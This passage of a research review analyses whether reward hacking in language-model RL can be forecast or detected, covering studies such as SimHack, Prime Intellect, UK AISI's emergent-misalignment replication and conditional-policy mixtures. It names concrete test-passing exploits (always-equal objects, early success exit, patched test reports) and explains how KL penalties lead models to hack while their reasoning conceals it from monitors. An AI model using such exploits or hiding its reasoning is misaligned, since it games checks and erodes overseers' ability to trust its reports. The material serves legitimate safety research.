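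The forecasts were accurate enough to help choose a prompt order. The researchers designed several new orders by hand, picked the four that looked best in simulation and used them in real runs. On average, hacking became dominant 96.6% later than with four standard orders, and the models produced slightly more correct code before that point. Across all eight orders, the rank correlation between simulated and real onset was 0.79.

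A small pilot does not always predict a larger model this well. In the *Echo Chamber* experiments, a small model settled on a different solution format from a larger one trained on the same mixture. SimHack may do better because it uses the small model only to estimate how probabilities change during training, and measures the starting probabilities on the large model. Its reference runs also use RL, so they provide some of the data on the new setting that no amount of SFT can.

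The simulator learns separate values for each training prompt, so it cannot forecast a run on new problems or in a new environment without further reference runs. Deng and colleagues tested only Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters, on short programming answers without written reasoning. They did not test long agentic tasks or loopholes that their detector did not cover.

All eight target recipes also started from the same model, so the correlation of 0.85 measures how well the simulator ranks recipes for one model. The main test does not cover the case where a developer has one recipe and is choosing between several base models. Finally, a model passes any limit such as one failure in a thousand long before half of all rollouts are hacks.

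### When the starting rate does predict the onset

Starting rates are better predictors when the honest task stays the same. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect describes secretly rewarding a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for using a particular word. In one set of experiments, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and only the rewarded word varied between runs.

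| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before RL | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Without exception, words with higher starting rates took fewer steps to become common. Above about 1%, each doubling of the starting rate shortened this by roughly three steps. The rarest word appeared in 47.7% of stories at step 100 and was still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that no starting rate is low enough to be safe. However, the lowest three rates correspond to one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories, so another sample could easily have ordered them differently.

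In other experiments, Prime Intellect kept the rewarded word ("silver") fixed and changed how the grader scored the visible task, a list of writing requirements. When the model scored only if it met every requirement, which it almost never did, the word appeared in half of its responses after 38 steps. Reaching that level took 47 steps when the visible task was so easy that the model had full marks from the start, and 77 steps when the model earned partial credit for seven requirements and could keep improving. Prime Intellect's explanation is that hacking grows fastest when the model has nothing more to learn from the visible task, either because it has already mastered the task or because the task is too hard.

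This agrees with Deng and colleagues' results. Starting rates can rank different hacks on the same task, but they may not rank the same hack across tasks or training recipes, because the competition from honest solutions changes.

### Adding the reward to the forecast

Two studies from November 2026 combine measurements of the starting model and the reward. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) measured how often honest attempts succeed. In their coding task, a model judges whether a program is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm, or it can answer "correct". Tests can never fully confirm that a program is correct, so a "correct" answer earns reward even when the program has a bug.

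Let b be the reward for answering "correct", r the reward for a confirmed bug, and p the share of the model's bug reports that the checker accepts before RL. On a buggy program, an honest attempt earns pr on average, and bluffing by answering "correct" earns b. The model should stay honest if pr/b is above 1. One of the coding models had a p of 0.735, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for the unchecked answer.

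The rule held for ratios above 1 but not always for ratios below it. Across seven combinations of model and task, including logic puzzles and mathematics, no run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model mostly bluffing. Some runs slightly below 1 also stayed honest, because the model got better at finding proof before bluffing took over. Too large a reward for bug reports led to false ones. At a ratio of 3, the two coding models called about half of all correct programs buggy.

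To show that those runs recovered because the model improved, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, with probability p. The expected reward started out the same, and the only difference was that it no longer rose as the model improved. On logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker recovered and ended 68–85% honest, while all four lottery runs collapsed into bluffing.

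Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar idea at a far larger scale. Beam is an open model with 501 billion parameters, and its RL campaign generated more than 100 million rollouts. The company's researchers found that behaviour after SFT did predict alignment-related behaviour after RL, as in Google DeepMind's comparison, but that rates could still change dramatically. Like Soubki and colleagues, they borrowed an equation from evolutionary biology. If π is the share of responses that show a behaviour and L is its log-odds, then

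dL/dt ≈ 2κη g π(1 − π).

Here g is the behaviour's reward advantage over the alternatives, in standard deviations, and κη is a constant for the recipe's learning speed. Behaviours with a positive g become more common, those with a negative g become rarer, and those with a g near zero stay at their SFT rate. The researchers estimated π and g from a few dozen groups of scored responses before RL, and fitted κη to a single completed run.

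The equation also explains why hacking can seem to appear suddenly. The product π(1 − π) is about 0.01 when a behaviour appears in 1% of responses and 0.25 when it appears in 50%, so its log-odds change about 25 times as fast at 50%. If g stayed constant, a behaviour starting at 0.1% would take about nine times as long to reach 50% as one starting at 1%. The times that Prime Intellect measured above 1% grew much more slowly than this, so g is probably not constant for every recipe.

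A related equation predicted how much each part of Beam's reward would rise. Across 318 runs, the correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a prediction from pass@k alone. This result doesn't test whether harm can be predicted. Reflection AI also reports that the behaviour equation correctly predicted whether misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different rewards, but the examples it gives are mild, such as unnecessary formatting. A few dozen groups are also too few to measure g for a hack that appears once in 10,000 responses.

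### Estimating hacks too rare to count

To measure such rare hacks, EleutherAI tried importance sampling, which estimates a small probability by making the event more common and then correcting for the change. The group trained a copy of GPT-OSS-20B to write exploits and collected the opening words of its reasoning. It then had the original model continue from these openings and counted the exploits. It weighted each exploit by the opening's probability under the original model divided by the opening's probability under the copy.

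Suppose the copy writes a certain opening 1% of the time and the original model writes it once in a million responses, so the weight is 0.0001. If all the openings were like this and 20% of the continuations were exploits, the estimated exploit rate would be 0.002%.

The estimates were far too low when exploits were rare. At the first checkpoint, the method gave a rate of about three in a billion, while direct sampling gave about three in 10,000, so a developer who used the estimate to certify the RL run as safe would have been wrong by a factor of about 100,000. The early estimates were too low because the method assumed that a model first reasons about cheating and then cheats, but most of the early exploits followed reasoning with no mention of cheating. The estimates came closer to the sampled rates only once exploits were common enough to count directly, and some later estimates exceeded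 100%.

The trend was more useful than the level. Using the slope over the first few checkpoints, EleutherAI perfectly separated six cases in which exploits later exceeded 10% from ten in which they did not. But eight of those ten came from models that the group had never trained on exploits, which made the task easy. All the training was also SFT, so the result may not carry over to RL, where EleutherAI says the method still needs testing.

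### Warning signs during RL

A developer who cannot forecast hacking before RL might still detect it early in the run. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tracked whether a model can identify the gap between its reward and its task, an ability they call PRIME. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with RL against incomplete tests. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether a limited test would accept it and, if so, how it would pass. Two other models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of solutions for which the Qwen model scored at least 4 on all three questions.

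The score passed 35% around step 124. Sustained hacking, which the researchers define as hacking in at least 25% of responses at two consecutive evaluations, began around step 164. The 25% threshold is half the one in SimHack, so the two onsets are not directly comparable.

The PRIME score also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hacking rate could. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of responses were hacks, the rate 20 steps later was 5% if the score was low, 18% if it was intermediate and 37% if it was high. Checkpoints that were already at 15–30% but had a low score had a later rate of 25%, below that of the high-score group.

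The score is less reliable for comparing models. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a low final score (10%) and hacked little (8%). But the instruction-trained Llama 3 8B model had the highest score in a comparison of model sizes and families (82%), yet hacked less (48%) than the other instruction-trained models of similar size. Its hacking rate was still far above the near-zero rate of Llama 3.1 8B in Khalifa and colleagues' environment.

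Simpler checks may work as well as the PRIME score when the hacks are obvious. The post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a 0.5-billion-parameter model that learned to copy a value from its prompt. A probe of the model's internal activations detected this almost perfectly, but so did a simple check of its output. The PRIME score is worth the extra effort only if it detects hacking before it is visible in the output.

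Beigi and colleagues also tested repairing the grader partway through training. At step 180, with hacking at about 40%, they switched to a reward based on the complete tests. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the PRIME score stayed at about 73%. When they restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A developer who measured only the hacking rate after the repair would have thought the model almost as safe as the original and missed how much faster it would start hacking again.

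## Knowledge of reward hacks, KL penalties and later misalignment

A model can contain knowledge of reward hacks without using them. After Beigi and colleagues repaired their grader, the model could still identify most of the hacks it had stopped using. A base model can pick up similar knowledge from web text, which contains plenty of advice on tricking programming tests. Developers would like to know whether such a model will hack during RL, and whether any hacking will spread to other kinds of misbehaviour.

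MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied both questions in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained a model on synthetic documents describing reward hacks, then applied RL in coding environments from the company's production training, where those hacks worked. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), who repeated the experiment in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the documents alone did not raise the model's misalignment score. Once the model learned to hack, its score rose on evaluations unrelated to the coding tasks. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow kind of misbehaviour makes it misbehave more broadly.

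A developer who tested that model for misalignment after training on the documents but before RL would have had no warning. But outsiders cannot tell how general the result is, because they have neither Claude's weights nor details of Anthropic's training. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) therefore rebuilt the experiment with open models and open software.

### Three hacks and four tests

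The coding environments can be hacked in the same three ways as Anthropic's. One is to return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the expected answer succeeds. Another is to exit with a success code before the tests run. The third is to add a configuration file that changes the test report to "passed".

MacDiarmid and colleagues averaged six evaluations into a malign generalisation score. Golechha and colleagues kept four of them:

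- open-ended questions from the original study of emergent misalignment
- questions about alignment, including self-preservation and autonomy
- Monitor Disruption, which tests whether the model interferes with a system that monitors it
- Frame Colleague, which tests whether it shifts blame onto a colleague.

They dropped a test that asks about the model's goals because its grader marked evasive answers, such as "I do not have goals", as misaligned. They also dropped a test in which the model has to decode a simple cipher before it can misbehave. Most of the open models could not decode it.

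The original graders also sometimes misclassified garbled reasoning from small models as strategic thinking. Golechha and colleagues replaced them all with Claude Opus 4.6 and a strict rubric, which counts a response as misaligned only if it shows something like clear malice, power-seeking or deliberate harm. This makes false alarms rarer, but it also puts the two studies' scores on different scales, so only the direction of the effects can be compared.

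### What the documents did before RL

The team used two sizes of Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). For Olmo, they started from checkpoints from the end of midtraining. OpenAI has not released base versions of GPT-OSS, so those models had already been through OpenAI's full post-training.

Each model trained twice on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and research papers, for roughly 150 million tokens in total. The models then went through a short round of SFT on 100,000 general examples. When Golechha and colleagues asked them general questions about reward hacking, they named one of the three specific hacks in 25–30% of answers, compared with 0–7% for models that hadn't trained on the documents.

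The models had learned about the hacks but rarely used them on coding problems when the prompt didn't describe them. The original models never cheated on these problems. Mild encouragement in the prompt raised the rate of cheating. When the prompt described the hacks explicitly, the documents made the GPT-OSS models more likely to cheat, but generally not the Olmo models.

Contrary to Anthropic's result, the documents alone raised the misalignment scores of two models, Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B. The scores of the two smaller models did not change significantly. The results may differ because the team trained on synthetic documents without mixing in other text, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested mixtures with ordinary pretraining text. Articles about AI systems cheating could affect a model differently when it trains on nothing else. The difference in graders could also explain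 the discrepancy.

### Which models hacked after RL

The researchers next trained each model with RL twice, using different random seeds. They applied no KL penalty and did not mention the hacks in the prompt. Both Olmo models learned to hack in both runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did in either run.

| Model | Did the documents alone raise misalignment? | Did the model learn to hack during RL? |
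|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | No | Yes |
| Olmo 32B | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-OSS 20B | No | No |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Yes | No |

Every combination occurs once, so in this small sample the change in misalignment before RL did not help predict which models would hack. The test with explicit descriptions would have been misleading, because in it the documents affected GPT-OSS more than Olmo, the reverse of what happened in RL. However, the RL prompts contained no descriptions, so they posed a somewhat different problem.

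The models' earlier training is a more likely explanation than their size. The Olmo models went into RL after one short round of SFT, while OpenAI had already trained the GPT-OSS models extensively to reason and to behave well. The experiment cannot show which part of that training mattered.

The misalignment scores of the four runs that learned to hack were:

| Run | Overall score | Open-ended questions | Alignment questions | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague |
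|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

The overall scores equal the sum of the four rates divided by six, so the two discarded tests apparently still count as zeros. Averaged over the four remaining tests, the scores would be 19.3%, 15.0%, 9.4% and 8.6%. Either way, Frame Colleague accounts for most of the score, contributing 65 of the 77 points in the first run's sum. A developer who had left it out would have thought the model from that run only slightly misaligned.

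Changing the random seed shifted the Frame Colleague rate by 26 points for Olmo 7B and 10 points for Olmo 32B. The overall scores differ much less, partly because in both models the run with the lower Frame Colleague rate had the higher Monitor Disruption rate. With two runs per model, this opposite movement could easily be a coincidence.

RL could raise a model's misalignment score without hacking being the cause, so Golechha and colleagues repeated the RL with the hacks disabled as a control. Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned after learning to hack than after the control run. The comparison was less clear for Olmo 7B, because its score drifted upwards even in the control. The larger model therefore provides better evidence that hacking caused the misalignment, although the smaller one had higher scores.

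SFT could produce a similar overall change. Fine-tuning Olmo 32B on insecure code, a standard way to cause emergent misalignment, raised its score by about 4 percentage points. Scores on the evaluation's two kinds of question barely changed, so a questionnaire would have missed most of the effect under SFT too.

### A recipe tuned until hacking appeared

The hacking rates come from a training recipe that the researchers had adjusted to produce hacking. They switched to harder programming problems, chosen so that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5%. Hacks therefore had little competition from honest solutions, which had slowed hacking in Deng and colleagues' runs.

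For the runs that relied on documents alone, they also sampled more responses per problem and raised the upper clipping limit. Both changes help a rare behaviour appear and spread. This suits a study of the consequences of hacking, but it makes the experiment weak evidence of how often knowledge of hacks leads to hacking in an ordinary training setup.

Golechha and colleagues also evaluated most models at a checkpoint they picked by hand, just after hacking peaked. The timing can matter because, in several long runs, the reward collapsed almost to zero after the model had learned to hack, and the model later learned to hack again, more robustly. A developer who tested a checkpoint between the collapse and the relearning would have found very little hacking. The researchers have no explanation for this pattern.

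### Why the misalignment was inconsistent

Hacking was far more reproducible in these experiments than the broader misalignment it was expected to cause. Golechha and colleagues suspect that three fixed hacks are too easy to memorise. A model that memorises them may learn little about cheating in general, whereas a wider range of hacks might teach it to look for exploits everywhere. They also suggest that open models have a weaker sense of being a particular assistant, so learning a bad behaviour has less effect on how they behave elsewhere.

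Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) provide some evidence against the memorisation explanation in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and the much larger Kimi K2.5 on a diverse set of hackable coding environments. Both models learned to hack, and the variety made the hacking general enough to carry over to environments built quite differently. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. However, neither model became egregiously misaligned.

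GPT-OSS 120B is also the model that did not hack in UK AISI's runs unless the prompt described the hacks. The same released model can therefore hack reliably or behave honestly depending on the RL environments, and no measurement of the model before RL could show which it will do.

### Four models under three KL penalties

In a second set of experiments, Golechha and colleagues left out the documents and instead used the system prompt to describe the hacks and ask the model not to use them. They trained all four models with KL penalties of β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02.

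All four models learned to hack with most of these β values, despite the instruction. In one run, Olmo 32B learned to hack and then stopped hacking. Further runs with Olmo 32B added β = 0.1 and varied how the prompt described the hacks. In these runs, smaller penalties led to faster hacking, and detailed descriptions in plain English produced hacking more consistently than vague hints or the actual code.

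The misalignment scores in this setting were mostly lower than in the runs with documents. These are the four most misaligned models from the main sweep:

| Model | β | Overall score | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | 0 | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B | 0.02 | 4.3% | 2% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0 | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 32B | 0 | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |

For Olmo 7B, the KL penalty made almost no difference to the score. In the further Olmo 32B runs, a run with vague hints and no penalty had the highest score, 8.6%, and a run with the same hints and β = 0.1 had the third highest, 4.4%. The main sweep's control run, where the hacks did not work, used β = 0.02 throughout. Comparing it with a hacking run at β = 0 therefore mixes the effect of hacking with any effect of the penalty.

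The team also accidentally combined the two approaches by giving the prompt that described the hacks to models trained on the documents. All four models now learned to hack, including both GPT-OSS models. Misalignment scores rose in three of them, with one Olmo 7B run reaching 14.8% overall and 71% on Frame Colleague. The score of GPT-OSS 120B fell significantly below the original model's, even though it had also learned to hack.

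### What these penalties allow

At the optimum under a KL penalty, RL multiplies the odds of a behaviour by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the extra reward the behaviour earns. In the sweep, Golechha and colleagues gave 1 point for putting the reasoning inside the required tags and another 4 if the response also passed the tests. On a problem the model cannot solve honestly, a correctly formatted hack therefore earns 4 points more than a correctly formatted failure.

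DAPO, the algorithm the team used, may rescale that gap by the group's standard deviation, but the post does not specify whether these runs kept that step. If a share p of a group passes and every response has the right format, the standard deviation is 4√[p(1 − p)], so the rescaled gap is

4 / (4√[p(1 − p)]) = 1/√[p(1 − p)].

The 4 cancels, and the rescaled gap has a minimum of 2, when half the group passes. The table uses the original gap of 4 and this minimum.

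| β | Odds multiplied by, gap of 4 | Odds multiplied by, gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | No limit |
| 0.005 | About 10³⁴⁷ | About 10¹⁷⁴ |
| 0.02 | About 10⁸⁷ | About 10⁴³ |
| 0.1 | About 2 × 10¹⁷ | About 5 × 10⁸ |

At β = 0.02, even the smaller multiplier would make a hack that starts at one response in a trillion practically universal. Moving from hacking once in a thousand responses to hacking every time takes about 6.9 nats of KL divergence. The penalty for that is 0.14 points, while each hack adds 4 points of reward. None of the three penalties in the main sweep, whether called "high" or "low", was nearly strong enough to prevent hacking at the optimum, so it is unsurprising that hacking appeared under all three.

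Real runs stop before they reach the optimum, and they may not even be optimizing toward it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that widely used RL libraries, including TRL, compute the gradient of the KL penalty incorrectly. UK AISI built its training code on TRL. The multipliers are therefore better treated as evidence that the penalty was weak than as forecasts of a hacking rate.

### The penalty changed the reasoning instead

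The penalty did not stop the hacking, but it changed what the models wrote before they hacked. Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Golechha and colleagues call this reasoning unfaithful if it does not match what the model then does. With a penalty of β = 0.02, models often wrote as if they were working on an honest solution and then submitted a hack, while without the penalty they more often discussed the hack first. In two Olmo 7B runs with similar hacking rates, unfaithful reasoning was much more common in the run with the penalty.

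The first post based this finding on very few runs. In a follow-up published in June 2026, UK AISI repeated the comparison with three seeds of Olmo 32B, and the penalty made the reasoning less faithful each time. In a single comparison with Qwen2.5-32B, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and almost 100% with it. The penalty accounted for only about 2–3% of the total training loss.

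The odds formula suggests how such a weak penalty could have this effect. A hack earns the same 4 points whether or not the reasoning mentions it. When two kinds of response earn equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the starting model's ratio between them, however small β is. Its hacks therefore divide between open and silent ones in the same proportion as the starting model's rare hacks.

In an invented example, the starting model discusses a hack in 0.01% of its responses and carries it out in half of those. It also hacks in 0.1% of the remaining responses, without discussing the hack. Open hacks then make up 0.005% of all responses and silent hacks about 0.1%, so about 95% of hacks are silent. At the KL-penalised optimum, nearly every response is a hack and 95% of them are still silent. Without a penalty, this ratio need not hold. Reasoning that discusses the hack leads to a reward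 half the time, compared with 0.1% of the time for other reasoning, so updates may strongly favour it whenever the model samples it.

Nobody has measured this split in the Olmo models before RL, but EleutherAI found that most early exploits in its own experiments followed reasoning that didn't mention cheating. If a starting model usually did mention cheating in its reasoning before a hack, however, the same argument implies that a KL penalty would keep it doing so.

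UK AISI similarly explains the effect by treating the KL penalty as a small hidden reward for reasoning that resembles the starting model's, which means reasoning about an honest solution. It borrows a framework by Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind that separates rewards for a model's output from rewards for its reasoning. These rewards conflict when a high-scoring output requires thinking that high-scoring reasoning cannot describe. UK AISI's graders did not explicitly reward the content of the reasoning, but the KL penalty did so implicitly.

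Two further experiments test this explanation. In one, the researchers applied the penalty only to the final code, not to the reasoning, and the rate of unfaithful reasoning fell by about half. This supports the view that pressure on the reasoning was partly responsible. The remaining half must have another cause, possibly that the models had memorised the three hacks and no longer needed to reason about them.

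In the other experiment, they kept the KL penalty on all the text and subtracted 0.5 points whenever a second model judged the reasoning unfaithful. The model still hacked, but its reasoning became almost entirely faithful. By the formula, a difference of 0.5 points at β = 0.02 multiplies the odds of hacking openly rather than silently by exp(25), or about 70 billion, so a deduction one-eighth the size of the reward for hacking is more than enough to favor open hacks. UK AISI warns that training on a judge's opinion of the reasoning could also teach a model to satisfy the judge.

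A model can hack silently only if it can find the hack without writing out its thoughts. UK AISI tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini on several environments with known exploits, and the models could almost always come up with one without reasoning. A hack that takes many steps to work out would be harder to hide this way.

### One behaviour, two readings

A developer who monitors hacking by reading a model's reasoning measures the hacking rate multiplied by the share of hacks that the reasoning reveals. Suppose a model hacks in 80% of its responses whether or not it is trained with a KL penalty, but its reasoning reveals 80% of the hacks without the penalty and 10% with it. The monitor would report a hacking rate of 64% without the penalty and 8% with it. Recalibrating the monitor on the model trained without the penalty would not help, because the penalty changes how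 the measured rate relates to the actual rate.

The same problem complicates UK AISI's finding on misalignment. Models that hacked with faithful reasoning had about three times the misalignment rate of models that hacked silently. This held both without a penalty and with a penalty plus the deduction for unfaithful reasoning. UK AISI suggests that a model that reasons openly about cheating may internalize it more deeply and generalize it further. If so, developers face a trade-off, because models that are easier to monitor become more misaligned.

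However, Golechha and colleagues also note that a model with unfaithful reasoning is harder to catch in alignment tests because it does not write down its aims. Some or all of the threefold gap might therefore come from differences in how much the grader could see. Grading only the models' actions, without their reasoning, would help separate the two explanations. The Olmo 7B runs in the main sweep give a reason to doubt the first, since their misalignment scores were 4.0% and 4.3% even though one reasoned much less faithfully than the other.

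The prompt used for testing can hide misalignment too. Golechha and colleagues tried 24 different opening lines on an Olmo 32B model that hacked and had a high misalignment score. Telling the model it was being evaluated lowered its score more than telling it to act ethically did. In a model that did not hack, the same kind of warning slightly raised the score. The samples were small and covered only two models, so this is only weak evidence that RL can change how a model reacts to being tested.

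Even the simple search for hacking words in the reasoning needed interpretation. The GPT-OSS models had learned to write two consecutive passages of reasoning and described the hack in only one of them. The search covered both, but a monitor that read only one could have missed the hack.

### When training acts directly on the reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a more direct version of the problem. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on the written reasoning. Over the run, the solutions showed more signs of reward hacking, while hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning less than half as often. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning more than tripled.

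A monitor that searched the reasoning for such terms would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the grader's direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. But in UK AISI's main experiments, no grader scored the content of the reasoning, and an ordinary KL penalty was enough.

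Such pressure does not always have a large effect. OpenAI accidentally graded written reasoning in some of its training, investigated, and concluded that the consequences were probably not substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely accepts this and estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised.

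Keeping the reasoning away from the grader may not fully protect it either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model trained only to produce safe-looking outputs can start to produce safe-looking reasoning as well. This happens because the model generalises from its outputs to its reasoning, and because safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, so RL reinforces both. For reward hacking in code, a developer can avoid relying on the reasoning by checking the submitted program for known exploits, as UK AISI did. For deception or hidden aims, there is often no equivalent check, so a fall in the measured rate after a change of training recipe could mean either less misbehaviour or less evidence of it.

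## Models that score alike before training and behave differently after it

A safety metric can correctly measure how a model behaves before RL and still be a poor guide to how it behaves afterwards. Two models can show a behaviour equally often before RL, and the same RL can then make it more common in one and less common in the other.

Suppose two models each answer any given question from sets A and B half the time and refuse it otherwise, so they can't be distinguished by how often they answer. For each response, each model in effect picks one of two policies (rules that give the probability of each response to a prompt) at random with equal probability. The first model's policies are to answer set A and refuse set B, or the reverse. The second model's are to answer everything or refuse everything. If both models are then rewarded for answering questions from set A, and only the rewarded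 policy remains after training, the first model will refuse all of set B and the second will answer all of it.

The models differ in a covariance. Let a be a policy's average reward on set A and b the share of set B that it answers. If RL multiplies each policy's weight by its reward and rescales the weights to sum to one, the share of set B that the model answers changes by

Δb = Cov(a, b) / ā,

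where ā is the average reward before the update. For the first model this is −0.25/0.5, which takes the share from 50% to zero. For the second it is +0.25/0.5, which takes it to 100%. Soubki and colleagues used the same relation to follow unrewarded traits, with single responses in place of policies. A base-model metric usually measures only the average of b, which is 50% for both models.

### Training on either set ruins the other

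Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built the first of these models from Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small Google model, in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They took 375 multiple-choice questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark and put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each. They wrote example responses for two policies, Alice and Bob. Alice opens with "I am Alice", answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B. Bob opens with "I am Bob", refuses under label A and answers correctly under label B.

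After SFT on these 1,500 examples, the model opened as Alice or Bob with about 50% probability each. When the researchers supplied the opening words, the model went on to answer or refuse as the matching policy should.

The researchers next ran RL on 480 questions with label A and rewarded only correct answers. After training, the model opened as Alice almost every time. Averaged over five runs, its accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while its accuracy on the same questions under label B fell from 0.40 to zero. RL on label B did the reverse. RL had changed which policy the model followed without making it forget how to answer, since its score under label A was close to the original Gemma's score of about 0.65.

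If Alice's share doubles, accuracy under label A should roughly double too, but it did not. Barzdukas and colleagues traced this to measuring accuracy with the model always choosing its most likely next token, which exaggerates small imbalances between the policies. In preliminary runs with ordinary sampling, accuracy doubled from 0.30 to 0.60.

They also varied the model, the labels and the form of the bad behaviour:

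| Variation | Accuracy on the trained set | Accuracy on the other set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3% → 79.1% | 38.5% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4% → 65.0% | 34.5% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.4% → 91.8% | 44.3% → 0% |
| Wrong answers instead of refusals | 40% → 65% | 40% → 15% |
| No labels, two different benchmarks | 17.2% → 34.3% | 36.5% → 0% |
| Policies marked by reasoning language | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

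In the last variation, no response names a policy. The model answers correctly under label A when it reasons in English and under label B when it reasons in Chinese, and otherwise refuses. RL under label B rewarded only the final answer, yet under label A, where no RL took place, the share of responses with Chinese reasoning rose from 40% to 95%. The run's KL penalty of β = 0.04 is far too weak to prevent such a switch at the KL-penalised optimum.

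A larger version used six labels and twenty policies, one for each way of choosing three labels to answer. RL on labels A, D and F left only the policy that answers exactly those three. Accuracy rose to about 60% on those labels and fell to zero on B, C and E. Barzdukas and colleagues had in mind a deceptive model that behaves well only on tasks where it expects to be trained. Such a model might begin RL unsure which tasks those are and would learn this during RL.

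### Which policies survive

Barzdukas and colleagues also analysed a simplified model in which the policies stay fixed and RL changes only their weights. The model is the mixture

π(y|x) = Σ wᵢ πᵢ(y|x), with wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σ exp(ηⱼ),

where RL adjusts the numbers η. Let rᵢ be the average reward of policy i on the training prompts and R̄ the average reward of the whole mixture. Following the gradient of R̄ gives

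dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄).

Let r* be the highest of the rewards, and assume they are not all equal. The researchers prove two results:

- If rᵢ < r*, then wᵢ(t) → 0 as training continues.
- If rᵢ = rⱼ = r* and wᵢ(0) > wⱼ(0), then wᵢ(t)/wⱼ(t) keeps increasing.

Every policy that gets less reward than the best one disappears. Among policies that tie for the best, the one that started out most common becomes more common relative to the others.

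The second result puts the effect described earlier in Geodesic's toy model on a firm footing. The proof sets vᵢ = exp(−ηᵢ). For two policies with equal rewards, the difference c = vⱼ − vᵢ never changes, and the ratio of their weights is

wᵢ/wⱼ = vⱼ/vᵢ = 1 + c/vᵢ.

Both policies earn more than the average, so both values of v shrink and the ratio grows. In the earlier example of careless and careful work, a 60–40 split became 81–19 at 5% failures. At 1% failures, it becomes about 89–11.

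Barzdukas and colleagues don't settle how far this goes, but their equations imply that it never stops. The changes in η sum to zero, so the product of all the v's stays constant. The v's of the losing policies grow without limit, so at least one winner's v must shrink to zero. Because the differences between the winners' v's are fixed, only the smallest can shrink to zero, and it belongs to the policy that started out most common. That policy's share approaches 100% unless two policies start with exactly equal shares.

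Whether training changes the ratio between equally rewarded policies depends on how it updates the weights. Barzdukas and colleagues note that the ratio stays fixed under the natural gradient, as it does at the KL-penalised optimum. A developer who knows the starting ratio therefore also needs to know which update rule the real training run resembles to calculate the final ratio.

One of their experiments shows something like amplification in a language model, although they did not design it as a test. They labelled questions with years and defined three policies, which answer questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse anything later. The SFT data contained examples of these policies in the proportions 80%, 15% and 5%. RL on questions from 2025 then rewarded the 2025 and 2026 policies equally. Afterwards the 2025 policy accounted for 81% of responses and the 2026 policy for at most 19%,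 so the ratio between them rose from three to one in the SFT data to more than four to one.

A second round of RL on questions from 2026 raised the 2026 policy to 96%. Accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero throughout. A developer who kept retraining this model on recent tasks would fix each year's failures without preventing the next year's.

### Two motives with the same training curve

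Geodesic applied the same mathematics to a model's motives. Its simulated model has one way of thinking that usually fails, an aligned one that succeeds, and a misaligned one that succeeds just as often in training but behaves differently elsewhere. Geodesic ran RL from several starting mixes of the aligned and misaligned motives. The training curves were identical, but only the run that started with more of the aligned motive behaved well outside training.

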